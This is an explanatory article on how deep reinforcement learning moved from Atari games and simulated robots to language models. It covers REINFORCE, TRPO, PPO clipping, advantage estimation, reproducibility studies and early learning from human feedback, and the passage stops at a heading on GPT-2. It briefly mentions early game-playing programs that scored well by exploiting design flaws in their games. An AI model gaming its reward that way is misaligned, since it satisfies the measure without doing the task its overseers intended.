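# How deep reinforcement learning moved from games to language models, and what the move teaches

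## Reinforcement learning, games and language models in brief

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, something scores the result, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Researchers developed much of the field on video games and simulated robots, where a computer can run millions of attempts quickly and the game supplies the score. From 2019 they applied the same methods to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They first trained these models on human judgements of text, and later on problems whose answers a program can check.

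### One game, step by step

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained neural networks to play seven Atari games using only the pixels and the score. In one of these games, Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, and earns points for each brick broken.

At every step the agent, the system being trained, is in some *state*. Mnih and colleagues defined the state as everything that had appeared on the screen so far and the moves already made, because a single frame does not show which way the ball is travelling. In practice they fed the network the last four frames. The agent picks an *action* from the joystick moves the game allows. The emulator, a program that imitates the old console, then computes the next screen. This change of state is called the *transition*. The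 *reward* is the change in the score. Researchers call a problem with these parts a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

What the agent has to maximise is the *return*, the sum of all rewards from the present step to the end of the game, with later rewards usually counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. *Part 1* of OpenAI's introduction to RL gives an intuitive reason for it (cash now is better than cash later) and a mathematical one (an infinite sum of rewards may not converge without it). As a rule of thumb, Stanford's *0. RL Basics* puts the effective horizon at roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, or about 100 steps when γ = 0.99. The Breakout agent acted on every fourth frame of a game running at 60 frames a second, so 100 steps was just under seven seconds of play.

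After ten million frames of training, the agent averaged 168 points on Breakout, compared with 31 for an expert human and 1.2 for random play. On Seaquest, a submarine game, it scored 1,705 points to the human's 28,010. Mnih and colleagues said the agent did poorly on such games because they need a strategy that extends over long periods. From the start, the agent had trouble connecting an action to a reward that arrives much later.

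### Policies, values and advantages

A *policy*, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The *value function*, V(s), is the expected return from state s if the agent follows the policy. Mnih and colleagues plotted their network's value estimates over 30 frames of Seaquest. The estimate jumped when an enemy appeared, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit, and fell back once the enemy disappeared.

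Their network estimated a closely related quantity, Q(s,a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s. Subtracting the state's value, V(s), gives the *advantage*, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), which measures how much better that action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. If the Breakout ball is dropping towards the left-hand corner, moving left has a positive advantage and moving right a negative one. While the ball is among the bricks, both advantages are close to zero. A *baseline* is any reference level that the training procedure subtracts from the return before it judges an action. The value function or a plain average of recent scores can serve as a baseline.

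RL methods also differ in which experience they can learn from. An *on-policy* method updates the policy only with data that the current version has just produced, while an *off-policy* method can reuse data from any point in training. The 2013 Atari agent learned off-policy: it stored its most recent million frames and trained on random samples of them. According to OpenAI's *Part 2*, methods of this sort get more out of each piece of data when they work, but they tend to be less stable than methods that adjust the policy directly. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models, Lambert credits the direct methods, which are mostly on-policy, with popularising RL for text. The algorithm that made Atari famous as a testbed is therefore related to the one later used for chatbots, but the later one was not developed from it.

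### REINFORCE, with two actions

The simplest member of that direct family is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced two decades before the Atari work. In modern notation its gradient is

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ (Gₜ − b) ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, J for the expected return, b for the baseline and E for an average over many attempts. Shifting the weights in the direction ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) makes the chosen action more probable. The factor in front of this term sets the size of the shift, and a negative factor reverses its direction.

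The probability of a whole game is the probability of the starting state multiplied by the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each transition. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The probabilities of the starting state and the transitions do not depend on θ, so their terms vanish from the gradient and only the policy's terms remain. We can therefore use the method without knowing how the emulator works. We also need only the reward's value, not a formula for it, so the reward can be a count of bricks or a person's verdict, and without that property the method could hardly have been used beyond games.

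An example with two actions shows the arithmetic. The policy has one weight, θ, and chooses action A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ) and action B otherwise. Williams showed that the gradient of the log-probability for this policy is 1 − p when it chooses A and −p when it chooses B. Suppose A always scores 10, B always scores 8, θ starts at 0 (so p = 0.5), and the learning rate, which scales every step, is 0.1.

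| Action drawn | Change in θ, no baseline | Change in θ, baseline of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| A (scores 10) | 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = +0.50 | 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = +0.05 |
| B (scores 8) | 0.1 × 8 × (−0.5) = −0.40 | 0.1 × (−1) × (−0.5) = +0.05 |
| Average of the two | +0.05 | +0.05 |

Both columns have the same average, which correctly favours A. But without a baseline, a single draw of B lowers the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.40, because the reward of 8 is positive. With the baseline, drawing either action raises it to about 0.51. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the action drawn, and a good baseline removes much of the noise. Williams's 1992 analysis gave no grounds for choosing the best baseline, and the question came back when researchers applied the method to text.

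Williams also worked out a version for episodes with many steps and a single reward at the end. Every step then gets the same factor, the final reward minus the baseline, whether or not it affected the outcome. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the 2017 method that OpenAI later used on language models, builds on the same gradient. It adds a learned value function and a limit on how far each update can move the policy.

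### The same quantities for text

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so it already fits the definition of a policy. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues treated OpenAI's GPT-2 as a policy. In one task, GPT-2 had to continue an excerpt from a book in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style.

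| | Breakout (2013) | GPT-2 continuing a book excerpt (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| State | Screens and moves so far | The excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens, plus the tokens added so far |
| Action | One of a few joystick moves | One of 50,257 tokens |
| Transition | The emulator computes the next screen | The chosen token joins the end of the text |
| Reward | Change in score, throughout the game | One score for the style of the finished text |
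| Discounting | Later rewards count for less | None (γ = 1) |
| End of episode | The game finishes | 24 tokens written |

The right-hand column shows one of two ways to set up the problem. The other treats the whole answer as a single action, so an episode has one step and no transitions. Lambert notes that many implementations do this.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the wish for scores

An Atari agent began with random weights. The researchers used the same design and training procedure for every game, but a network trained on one game could not play another well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts. A language model, by contrast, has already been trained on text when RL begins. *Pretraining* adjusts the network's weights until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text, mostly from the web, and the network learns grammar, facts and a range of skills as a result. *Supervised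 fine-tuning* then trains it to predict tokens in a much smaller set of examples of the desired behaviour, such as questions paired with good answers.

Both stages train the model by imitation. As Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Training on demonstrations helps, but someone has to write each one, and they show the model what a good answer looks like without marking which of its own answers are bad. Ziegler and colleagues had in mind tasks that had few or no such examples and where automatic measures, such as counting the words a summary shares with a reference summary, were poor substitutes for what people wanted. People can often tell a good result from a bad one even when they can't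 write or define a good one, and a method that learns from scores can use that ability.

In an early experiment, Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 human comparisons to train a model whose continuations people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues, also at OpenAI, fine-tuned the much larger GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, trained a reward model on rankings of outputs to stand in for the human judge, and then optimised the fine-tuned model against it with PPO. People preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to a baseline with only the supervised stage in 73.4% of comparisons. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Most of the judges were contractors whose preferences had trained the model, which could have biased the results, but labellers who had supplied no training data preferred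 InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate.

### KL divergence

A policy that starts out capable can also lose what it has. Ziegler and colleagues expected that chasing a positive-sentiment score without restraint would leave their model writing incoherent text. They therefore kept a frozen copy of the starting model, now usually known as the *reference model*, and charged the policy for moving away from it. The charge uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions π and ρ over the same outcomes y:

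KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / ρ(y) )

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In the earlier two-action example, if the reference model chooses A half the time and the trained policy chooses it 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Unlike an ordinary distance, KL divergence can change when the two distributions are swapped, and here it rises to about 0.51 nats.

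Nobody can compute this sum over every possible text, so Ziegler and colleagues subtracted β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) from the score of each sampled continuation y of a prompt x, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over many samples, this penalty approximates β times the divergence. In one experiment they steered training towards a divergence of 8 nats. At that level, a typical continuation is about 3,000 times (e⁸) as probable under the trained policy as under the reference model. Spread over 24 tokens, this is a modest change at each token.

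### From Atari to agents

- 2013–2015: DeepMind trains Atari agents from pixels; in 2015 Schulman and colleagues publish PPO's forerunner, Trust Region Policy Optimization.
- 2017: Schulman and colleagues publish PPO; Christiano and colleagues train simulated robots and Atari agents on human feedback, the start of what became RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback).
- 2019: Ziegler and colleagues apply PPO and human comparisons to GPT-2.
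- 2020: Stiennon and colleagues extend the approach to summarising text.
- 2022: OpenAI publishes InstructGPT and, in November, releases ChatGPT.
- 2024: The open Tülu 3 recipe adds RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers, on about 10,000 prompts.
- 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes DeepSeek-R1, a model it trained at large scale on checkable reasoning problems.
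- 2026: Several developers train specialist models with extensive RL, then distil them into one, often to serve as a coding agent; Lambert, in *Training Overview*, counts nine specialists behind Kimi K3.

Over those years, deep reinforcement learning went from choosing among a handful of joystick moves to choosing among tens of thousands of tokens, and from starting with untrained networks to starting with networks already trained on much of the web. Which of its assumptions still held, and what did researchers use in place of those that did not? The 2013 Atari paper mentions earlier game-playing programs that scored well by exploiting design flaws in the games, so how much of the later trouble with language models could people have foreseen? Simpler methods such as REINFORCE were available the whole time, so why did laboratories choose PPO and its relatives?

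## What PPO was built to do in games and simulated robots

An RL agent makes its own training data, so if a bad training step makes it play worse, it then has to learn from that worse play. A network that classifies photographs can repair the damage in the next step because its photographs stay the same. The agents of the 2010s also began with random weights, so their first data came from aimless movement and contained little information about which actions helped. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, point out that gradient noise grows with the length of the task, because the effect of one action gets mixed up with the effects of the actions before and after it.

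The two-action policy from the REINFORCE example shows how much harm one step can do. It chooses A (which scores 10) half the time and B (which scores 8) otherwise. Suppose we raise the learning rate from 0.1 to 1.25 and use no baseline. A single draw of B then changes θ by 1.25 × 8 × (−0.5) = −5, and the probability of A falls from 50% to 0.7%. The agent now tries the better action about once in 150 attempts, so it rarely gets the experience needed to correct the mistake.

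A smaller learning rate avoids this but wastes data, and REINFORCE already wastes a lot. It is on-policy, so after one update the agent should throw its batch away and play again. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) wanted to take many gradient steps on each batch, but with the ordinary policy gradient this often led to updates so large that they destroyed the policy.

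### The trust region

PPO's forerunner, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), set out to find how far a policy can safely move. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, started from a *surrogate objective*, a stand-in for the return that the agent can estimate from data it already has:

L(θ) = E[ (π_θ(a|s) / π_old(a|s)) · A(s,a) ]

The average runs over states and actions that the old policy produced. The fraction reweights the actions, so if the new policy would take an action twice as often, that action's advantage counts double. The surrogate ignores that a changed policy will also end up in different states. This hardly matters for very small changes, and at the old policy the surrogate has the same slope as the true return, but for larger changes the surrogate can be badly wrong.

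Schulman and colleagues proved a limit on the error. Adding the old policy's return to the surrogate, suitably scaled, gives an estimate of the new policy's return, and

true return ≥ estimated return − C · KL_max, with C = 4εγ/(1−γ)²

Here KL_max is the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any state, and ε is the largest absolute advantage. The two sides are equal at the old policy, so any step that raises the right-hand side raises the true return by at least as much. Repeatedly maximising the right-hand side therefore never makes the policy worse.

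C is too large to be practical. With γ = 0.99 it comes to 39,600ε, so if the largest advantage is 1, a divergence of 0.01 nats carries a penalty of 396 points of return. An agent that followed the theory would barely change its policy at each update. Schulman and colleagues therefore dropped the penalty and maximised the surrogate while keeping the average KL divergence between the old and new policies within a limit δ, which they set at 0.01 for their simulated robots. The policies inside this limit form the *trust region*. The proof does not cover this practical version, which uses the average divergence instead of the worst case and does not account for errors in the estimated advantages.

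TRPO still worked well on simulated robots, which learned to swim, hop and walk. An older method with a fixed penalty, the natural policy gradient, never got the hopper or the walker to move forward. Results on seven Atari games were mixed. The better of two TRPO variants scored 7,732.5 on Q*bert, where the 2013 Atari agent had scored 1,952, but only 34.2 on Breakout, where the earlier agent had averaged 168. These results came from a single run per game.

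However, TRPO is awkward to use. Each update needs information about the curvature of the KL divergence as well as its slope, which adds computation and code. The PPO paper notes that TRPO does not work with networks that use random noise such as dropout, or with a policy and value function that share weights.

### Clipping the ratio

PPO keeps the surrogate and replaces the constraint with a change to the objective that ordinary gradient methods can handle. Write r for the ratio π_θ(a|s) / π_old(a|s). The clipped objective is

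L_CLIP(θ) = E[ min( r·A, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A ) ]

In this formula, ε is the clip range, usually 0.2, and is unrelated to the ε in the TRPO bound. When ε is 0.2, the clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. Suppose the old policy gave an action a probability of 0.10.

| Advantage | New probability | Ratio | r·A | Clipped term | Objective (the smaller) | Effect of the gradient |
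|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.13 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| +1 | 0.07 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Raises the probability |
| −1 | 0.07 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |
| −1 | 0.13 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Lowers the probability |

In the top row, the action turned out well and its probability has already risen by 30%. The objective is capped at 1.2, so raising the probability further doesn't increase it, and the gradient is zero. In the third row, the action turned out badly and its probability has already dropped by 30%. The objective stays at −0.8 however much further the probability drops, so the gradient is again zero. In the other two rows, the policy has moved the wrong way, perhaps because an update for some other action changed the same weights. Taking the smaller of the two terms keeps the gradient from being zero in these rows, so training can undo the error.

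Clipping removes the incentive to move a policy too far from the old one, but it does not pull the policy back if it has already moved too far. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, notes that every policy on the flat part of the objective gets the same score, including policies well outside the trust region. Clipping also depends only on the action the agent took. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a one-sample estimate of the real divergence between the old and new policies, perhaps good enough for a few joystick moves but poorly suited to a large vocabulary.

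The limit applies to one batch at a time. With each new batch, the current policy becomes the "old" policy and the allowed range is reset around it, so the policy can move any distance from its starting point over a whole run. This suited an agent that began at random and had no earlier behavior worth preserving. The KL penalty that Ziegler and colleagues later added for GPT-2 differs because it measures the policy's distance from a frozen model.

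In each PPO iteration, several copies of the agent play for a fixed number of steps. The program estimates an advantage for every step, shuffles the steps into small groups called minibatches, and passes over the whole batch several times, taking a gradient step on each minibatch. In the 2017 robot experiments, a batch held 2,048 steps, a minibatch held 64, and training made ten passes, for a total of 320 gradient steps where REINFORCE would take one. When the policy and the value function share a network, the objective also includes the value function's squared prediction error. It can also include an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the choice of actions varied so that the agent keeps exploring.

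### Estimating the advantage

Everything above needs a number for A, and the agent can only estimate it. PPO uses *generalized advantage estimation*, which Schulman and Moritz's paper had analysed two years earlier and combined with TRPO. It begins with the one-step surprise

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where rₜ is now the reward again. The surprise is positive when the reward plus the value of the next state exceeds what the value function predicted. The estimate then adds up the present and later surprises with shrinking weights:

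Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the first surprise and depends heavily on the value function. With λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel and leave the actual return minus V(sₜ), which is the estimate REINFORCE uses with a learned baseline.

Suppose a three-step episode has a single reward of 1 at the end, γ = 1, and the value function predicts 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 at the three steps. The surprises are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. The first action gets an advantage of 0.1 when λ = 0, about 0.48 when λ = 0.95, and 0.5 when λ = 1. If the value function instead wrongly predicts 0.2 for the middle state, the first action's advantage with λ = 0 becomes −0.3, and training would discourage a move that did no harm. With λ = 0.95 the advantage falls only slightly, to about 0.46, and with λ = 1 it stays at 0.5.

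This error is the *bias* that a low λ introduces, and collecting more data does not average it out. A high λ instead adds *variance*, because the estimate for the first action includes the randomness of every later step and so varies more from one episode to the next. The discount γ involves the same tradeoff, but a γ below 1 adds bias even when the value function is perfect, whereas a λ below 1 does so only when the value function is wrong.

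In Schulman and colleagues' tests, intermediate values did best. A simulated two-legged robot learned best with λ between 0.96 and 0.99 and γ between 0.99 and 0.995, and it learned a stable run from the equivalent of 5.8 days of experience. For a robot learning to stand up, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 gave roughly the same result. The PPO paper used λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99 throughout. With these settings, surprises more than about 17 steps ahead count for little, since 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.95) is roughly 17.

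### The 2017 tests

Schulman and Wolski's team first compared versions of the objective on seven tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The tasks included making a two-dimensional "half cheetah" run and a one-legged hopper hop. The policies were small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. The team trained each version three times on each task, for a million steps each time, with a different random seed to vary the run's random choices. They rescaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1.

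| Objective | Average score |
|---|---|
| No clipping or penalty | −0.39 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| KL penalty that adjusts itself, best setting | 0.74 |
| Fixed KL penalty, best setting | 0.72 |

With neither clipping nor a KL penalty, the half cheetah ended up far worse than a random policy, which pulled the average score below zero. The gap between clipping and the KL penalties was much smaller, and with 21 runs behind each figure, it is weak evidence for preferring one to the other. The self-adjusting penalty doubled in strength when the policy had moved too far and halved when it had moved too little.

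With ε = 0.2, PPO beat tuned versions of TRPO, a gradient-free search method and three other policy-gradient methods on almost all the robot tasks. The team also trained a three-dimensional humanoid to run towards a moving target and get up off the ground while cubes hit it.

"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compares PPO on 49 Atari games with A2C, a simpler policy-gradient method, and ACER, a more complicated one that reuses old experience. PPO had the highest average score over the whole of training in 30 games, ACER in 18 and A2C in one. Over the last 100 episodes, ACER won 28 games, PPO 19 and A2C one, with one tie. So PPO learned faster, but ACER more often finished with the higher score. On Breakout, PPO averaged 274.8 and ACER 456.4. PPO scored 1,204.5 on Seaquest, the submarine game that the 2013 agent had failed to master, and all three methods scored zero on Venture.

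The settings changed between the two kinds of task:

| | MuJoCo robots | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per batch | 2,048 | 1,024 (8 copies × 128) |
| Passes over each batch | 10 | 3 |
| Minibatch size | 64 | 256 |
| Clip range | 0.2 | 0.1, shrinking to 0 |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.00025, shrinking to 0 |
| γ and λ | 0.99 and 0.95 | 0.99 and 0.95 |

Schulman and colleagues argued that PPO balances speed, data efficiency and simplicity. They said that turning an ordinary policy-gradient program into PPO takes only a few lines of code.

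### Larger games and real hands

OpenAI soon used PPO on much harder problems, including training OpenAI Five, a team of agents that beat the reigning world champions, OG, at the five-against-five battle game Dota 2 in 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists Wolski, the second author of the PPO paper, as a contributor. It also credits Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor with the first version of Rapid, a training system they built to show what large-scale computing could do for RL. OpenAI also used PPO to train the robot hand in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), which learned in simulation to turn an object in its fingers.

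Robotics researchers still use PPO, but with larger batches. *TopoRetarget* (2026) trains simulated robot hands with 163,840 samples per PPO iteration, 80 times as many as in PPO's original robot tests. *DexWeave* (2026), which trains humanoids to walk while handling objects, uses 98,304. Both randomly vary physical quantities such as friction during training so that the policy does not depend on one exact simulation. Batches this large are practical because collecting more experience in a simulator takes only more computing time.

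### Seeds, code and tuning

Researchers published doubts about such results within months. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran TRPO on the half cheetah ten times, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two averages differed by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.0016), as if they came from different algorithms. The PPO paper had used three seeds. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that every deep RL paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five or fewer, as had their own.

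Scores also depended on the implementation. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of TRPO on the half cheetah with the same settings and got average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205. The lowest came from OpenAI's Baselines library, the implementation that the PPO paper had used. When they compared PPO with TRPO at default settings, PPO scored much higher on the half cheetah, but TRPO scored higher on the hopper, the walker and the swimmer, and on the hopper and swimmer the confidence intervals did not overlap. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that PPO is better in general. They also found both methods steadier than two other popular algorithms.

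They also found that PPO scored 2,790 on the hopper with a policy network of two 64-unit layers, but 61 when the layers had 400 and 300 units and nothing else changed. The average KL divergence of an update was about 33 times as large with the bigger network. The same clip range failed to keep that network's updates small until the other settings were retuned.

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) studied why PPO outperformed TRPO. In the Baselines code they found nine additions that the PPO paper barely described or left out. The code rescaled and clipped the rewards, normalised and clipped the observations, and limited the size of the gradient. It also clipped changes in the value function, sometimes lowered the learning rate during training, and used particular initial weights and a particular activation function. None of these additions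 is specific to PPO, so the researchers could add them to TRPO or remove them from PPO. They trained at least 80 agents for each figure.

| Average reward | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with the additions but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

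On each task, the largest gain from the additions exceeded the largest difference between PPO and TRPO. On the humanoid, TRPO with the additions clearly beat PPO. PPO still worked without the clipping, and on the humanoid, removing it made no real difference.

The settings that Engstrom and colleagues list may explain how this fits with the score of −0.39 in the 2017 table. They tuned each version separately, and the best learning rate for the policy was between 5 and 7.5 times smaller without clipping than with it. The 2017 comparison kept the learning rate the same. On this reading, clipping does restrain the policy, and its practical benefit is allowing larger steps, but careful tuning can provide much of the same safety.

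Engstrom and colleagues also found that clipping does not keep the ratio within its range. In their humanoid runs, the largest ratios regularly exceeded 1 + ε. The first gradient step on each batch starts with every ratio at exactly 1, where clipping has no effect, so only the learning rate and the gradient determine its size. The average KL divergence nevertheless stayed small in well-tuned runs, so PPO kept to something like TRPO's trust region even though clipping did not enforce the limit on the ratio.

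The largest of these studies was more favorable to PPO. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) put more than 50 design choices into one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. When they drew each objective's own settings at random, PPO's objective did best on four of the robots and was among the best on the fifth. When they gave every objective its best settings, PPO's objective still led on the two hardest robots and was among the best on the other three. The plain policy gradient and a method called V-trace did worst, and Andrychowicz and colleagues concluded that some limit on the size of updates is crucial when training reuses data. Their starting configuration was close to PPO's defaults, which may have helped PPO. However, the two hardest robots were not in PPO's original tests, so nobody had tuned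 those defaults for them.

They were most surprised by the importance of the starting policy, which papers rarely mentioned. Shrinking the initial weights in the policy's last layer, so that the robot began with small movements that hardly depended on what it observed, raised performance on the humanoid by 66%. The discount factor also mattered a lot. Extra KL penalties and entropy bonuses helped on only one of the five robots, perhaps because clipping and a well-chosen starting policy had already made them unnecessary.

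So a program needed more than the PPO formula to reach the published scores. Practitioners eventually listed the additional details in *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization*, which is cited in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The advice about seeds has lasted too. "A single lucky seed is not evidence," according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

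Some details of PPO's original code have lasted despite little evidence that they help. The code clipped changes in the value function, a step missing from the 2017 paper. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that this clipping hurt performance at every threshold they tried, but six years later *DexWeave* still uses it to train its humanoids.

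## How the method passed from Atari to text, paper by paper

### RL for text before human feedback

Researchers trained text systems with RL for several years before OpenAI tried PPO on GPT-2. Most took the reward from an automatic metric that compares the system's output with a reference text written by a person. BLEU, the usual metric for translation, counts the runs of words that the two texts share, and ROUGE does much the same for summaries. Ziegler and colleagues' survey of this work goes back to *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato and colleagues, 2015), which used both metrics as rewards.

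RL offered a possible fix for a weakness of supervised training. A model trained to predict the next word of human text sees only human text during training, but when it writes, it has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes. RL trains the model on text it has written itself and scores the finished text.

The metrics were the weak point. Paulus and colleagues, who trained a summariser on ROUGE in 2017, concluded that optimising a single metric like it "can be detrimental to the model quality". In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues compared ROUGE scores with human preferences. When two summaries came from supervised models, the one people preferred had the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. When both came from models trained on human feedback, the figure fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

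People could rate the output instead, but their ratings cost far more than a metric. Nguyen and colleagues (2017) therefore simulated the raters in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*. In a "bandit" problem, the system sees a score only for the output it chose. The score here was BLEU, distorted with several error models to imitate human raters. A year later, Kreutzer and colleagues trained translation systems on ratings from real people.

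This line of work also supplied the KL penalty that became central to RLHF. In 2017 Jaques and colleagues fine-tuned a music generator on rewards from music theory, using a KL penalty to keep it close to a frozen copy of the original model and preserve what it had learned. In 2019 they applied a similar method to dialogue. Ziegler and colleagues credit those two papers for their own KL penalty.

### Clips of robots and Atari games

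The reward model came from games and robotics. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on tasks that people can judge but cannot easily score with a formula. An Atari agent needs thousands of hours of play, so nobody could rate all of it. The researchers asked people about less than 1% of the agent's experience and trained a neural network to predict the reward for the rest.

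A person saw two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, called a tie, or said that the two could not be compared. The average answer took three to five seconds. The reward model gave every step a predicted reward, and Christiano and colleagues added these up over each clip to get totals R₁ and R₂. They then assumed that

P(person prefers clip 1) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

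This is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for turning pairwise comparisons into scores. Chess ratings work on the same principle. If clip 1 leads by one point, the formula gives it a 73% chance of winning, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. Training adjusted the reward model to make the people's choices as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted chance never exceeded 95%, however large the lead.

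They preferred comparisons to scores because people gave comparisons more consistently. On the robot tasks, comparisons also worked much better in a test with simulated answers, where inconsistency was not an issue. On the Atari games, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

Predicted rewards left an ordinary RL problem, and Christiano and colleagues pointed out that any suitable algorithm could solve it. They used A2C for Atari and TRPO for the robots; PPO came out a month later. They chose policy-gradient methods because the reward model kept changing as new answers arrived, and these methods had worked with changing rewards before. They used settings that already worked with ordinary rewards and adjusted only TRPO's entropy bonus. Researchers could now use an existing RL algorithm with few changes, and the first language-model papers did the same.

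"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" covered the score on the Atari screen with a black box so that the agent would learn only from human feedback. It also stopped telling the agent when an episode ended, because a game that ends when the player dies would reveal that dying is bad.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues also ran the method with a simulated judge that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Agents trained with 1,400 of this judge's answers did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, possibly because the learned reward also credited behaviour that usually comes just before success. Human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, except on a four-legged robot called Ant,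 where they were more useful. People judging Ant were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be useful guidance.

Atari was harder. Christiano and colleagues used the seven games from the 2013 Atari paper and collected 5,500 human comparisons for each. With simulated answers, the agents came close to ordinary RL on Beam Rider and Pong, but on Breakout they scored only about 20 points, or 50 with enough answers, compared with an average of 168 for the 2013 agent. Agents trained on human answers usually did as well as those trained on the same number of simulated ones, or slightly worse. On Q*bert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level. On the driving game Enduro, it beat A3C (a close relative of A2C) trained on the real score, because an untrained agent rarely overtakes another car by chance and people gave credit for getting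 close. Each of these human results comes from a single run, so the smaller differences mean little given the variation between seeds that Henderson and colleagues found in the same year.

In the best-known result, the one-legged hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour. The task had no score to compare the result against. Another 800 comparisons taught the half cheetah to move forward on one leg. The backflip shows that about an hour of human judgement could replace a reward function that nobody knew how to write. However, the researchers made these comparisons themselves, so the result does not show that an untrained contractor could have taught the backflip. Feedback was also inexpensive. For a typical Atari run, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage,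 compared with about $25 for computing.

As a further safeguard, the 2017 system used an *ensemble* of three reward models, each trained on a different random sample of the answers, and averaged their predictions. It also drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and showed people the pairs on which the three models disagreed most. When Christiano and colleagues chose the pairs at random instead, the system did better on some tasks.

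### Demonstrations first

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, dropped the disagreement-based selection, which had done no better than random choice and had slowed training. Their main change was to train the starting policy to imitate recordings of an expert player. The agent then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons per game. Most of the answers were again simulated.

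The agent did better than pure imitation in seven of nine games and better than a human in two. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent that moves at random rarely achieves anything, comparisons without demonstrations led to no progress. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Ibarz and colleagues also replaced the policy-gradient method with a descendant of the off-policy algorithm in the 2013 Atari paper, and learning from comparisons still worked.

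### GPT-2 and the Baselines code

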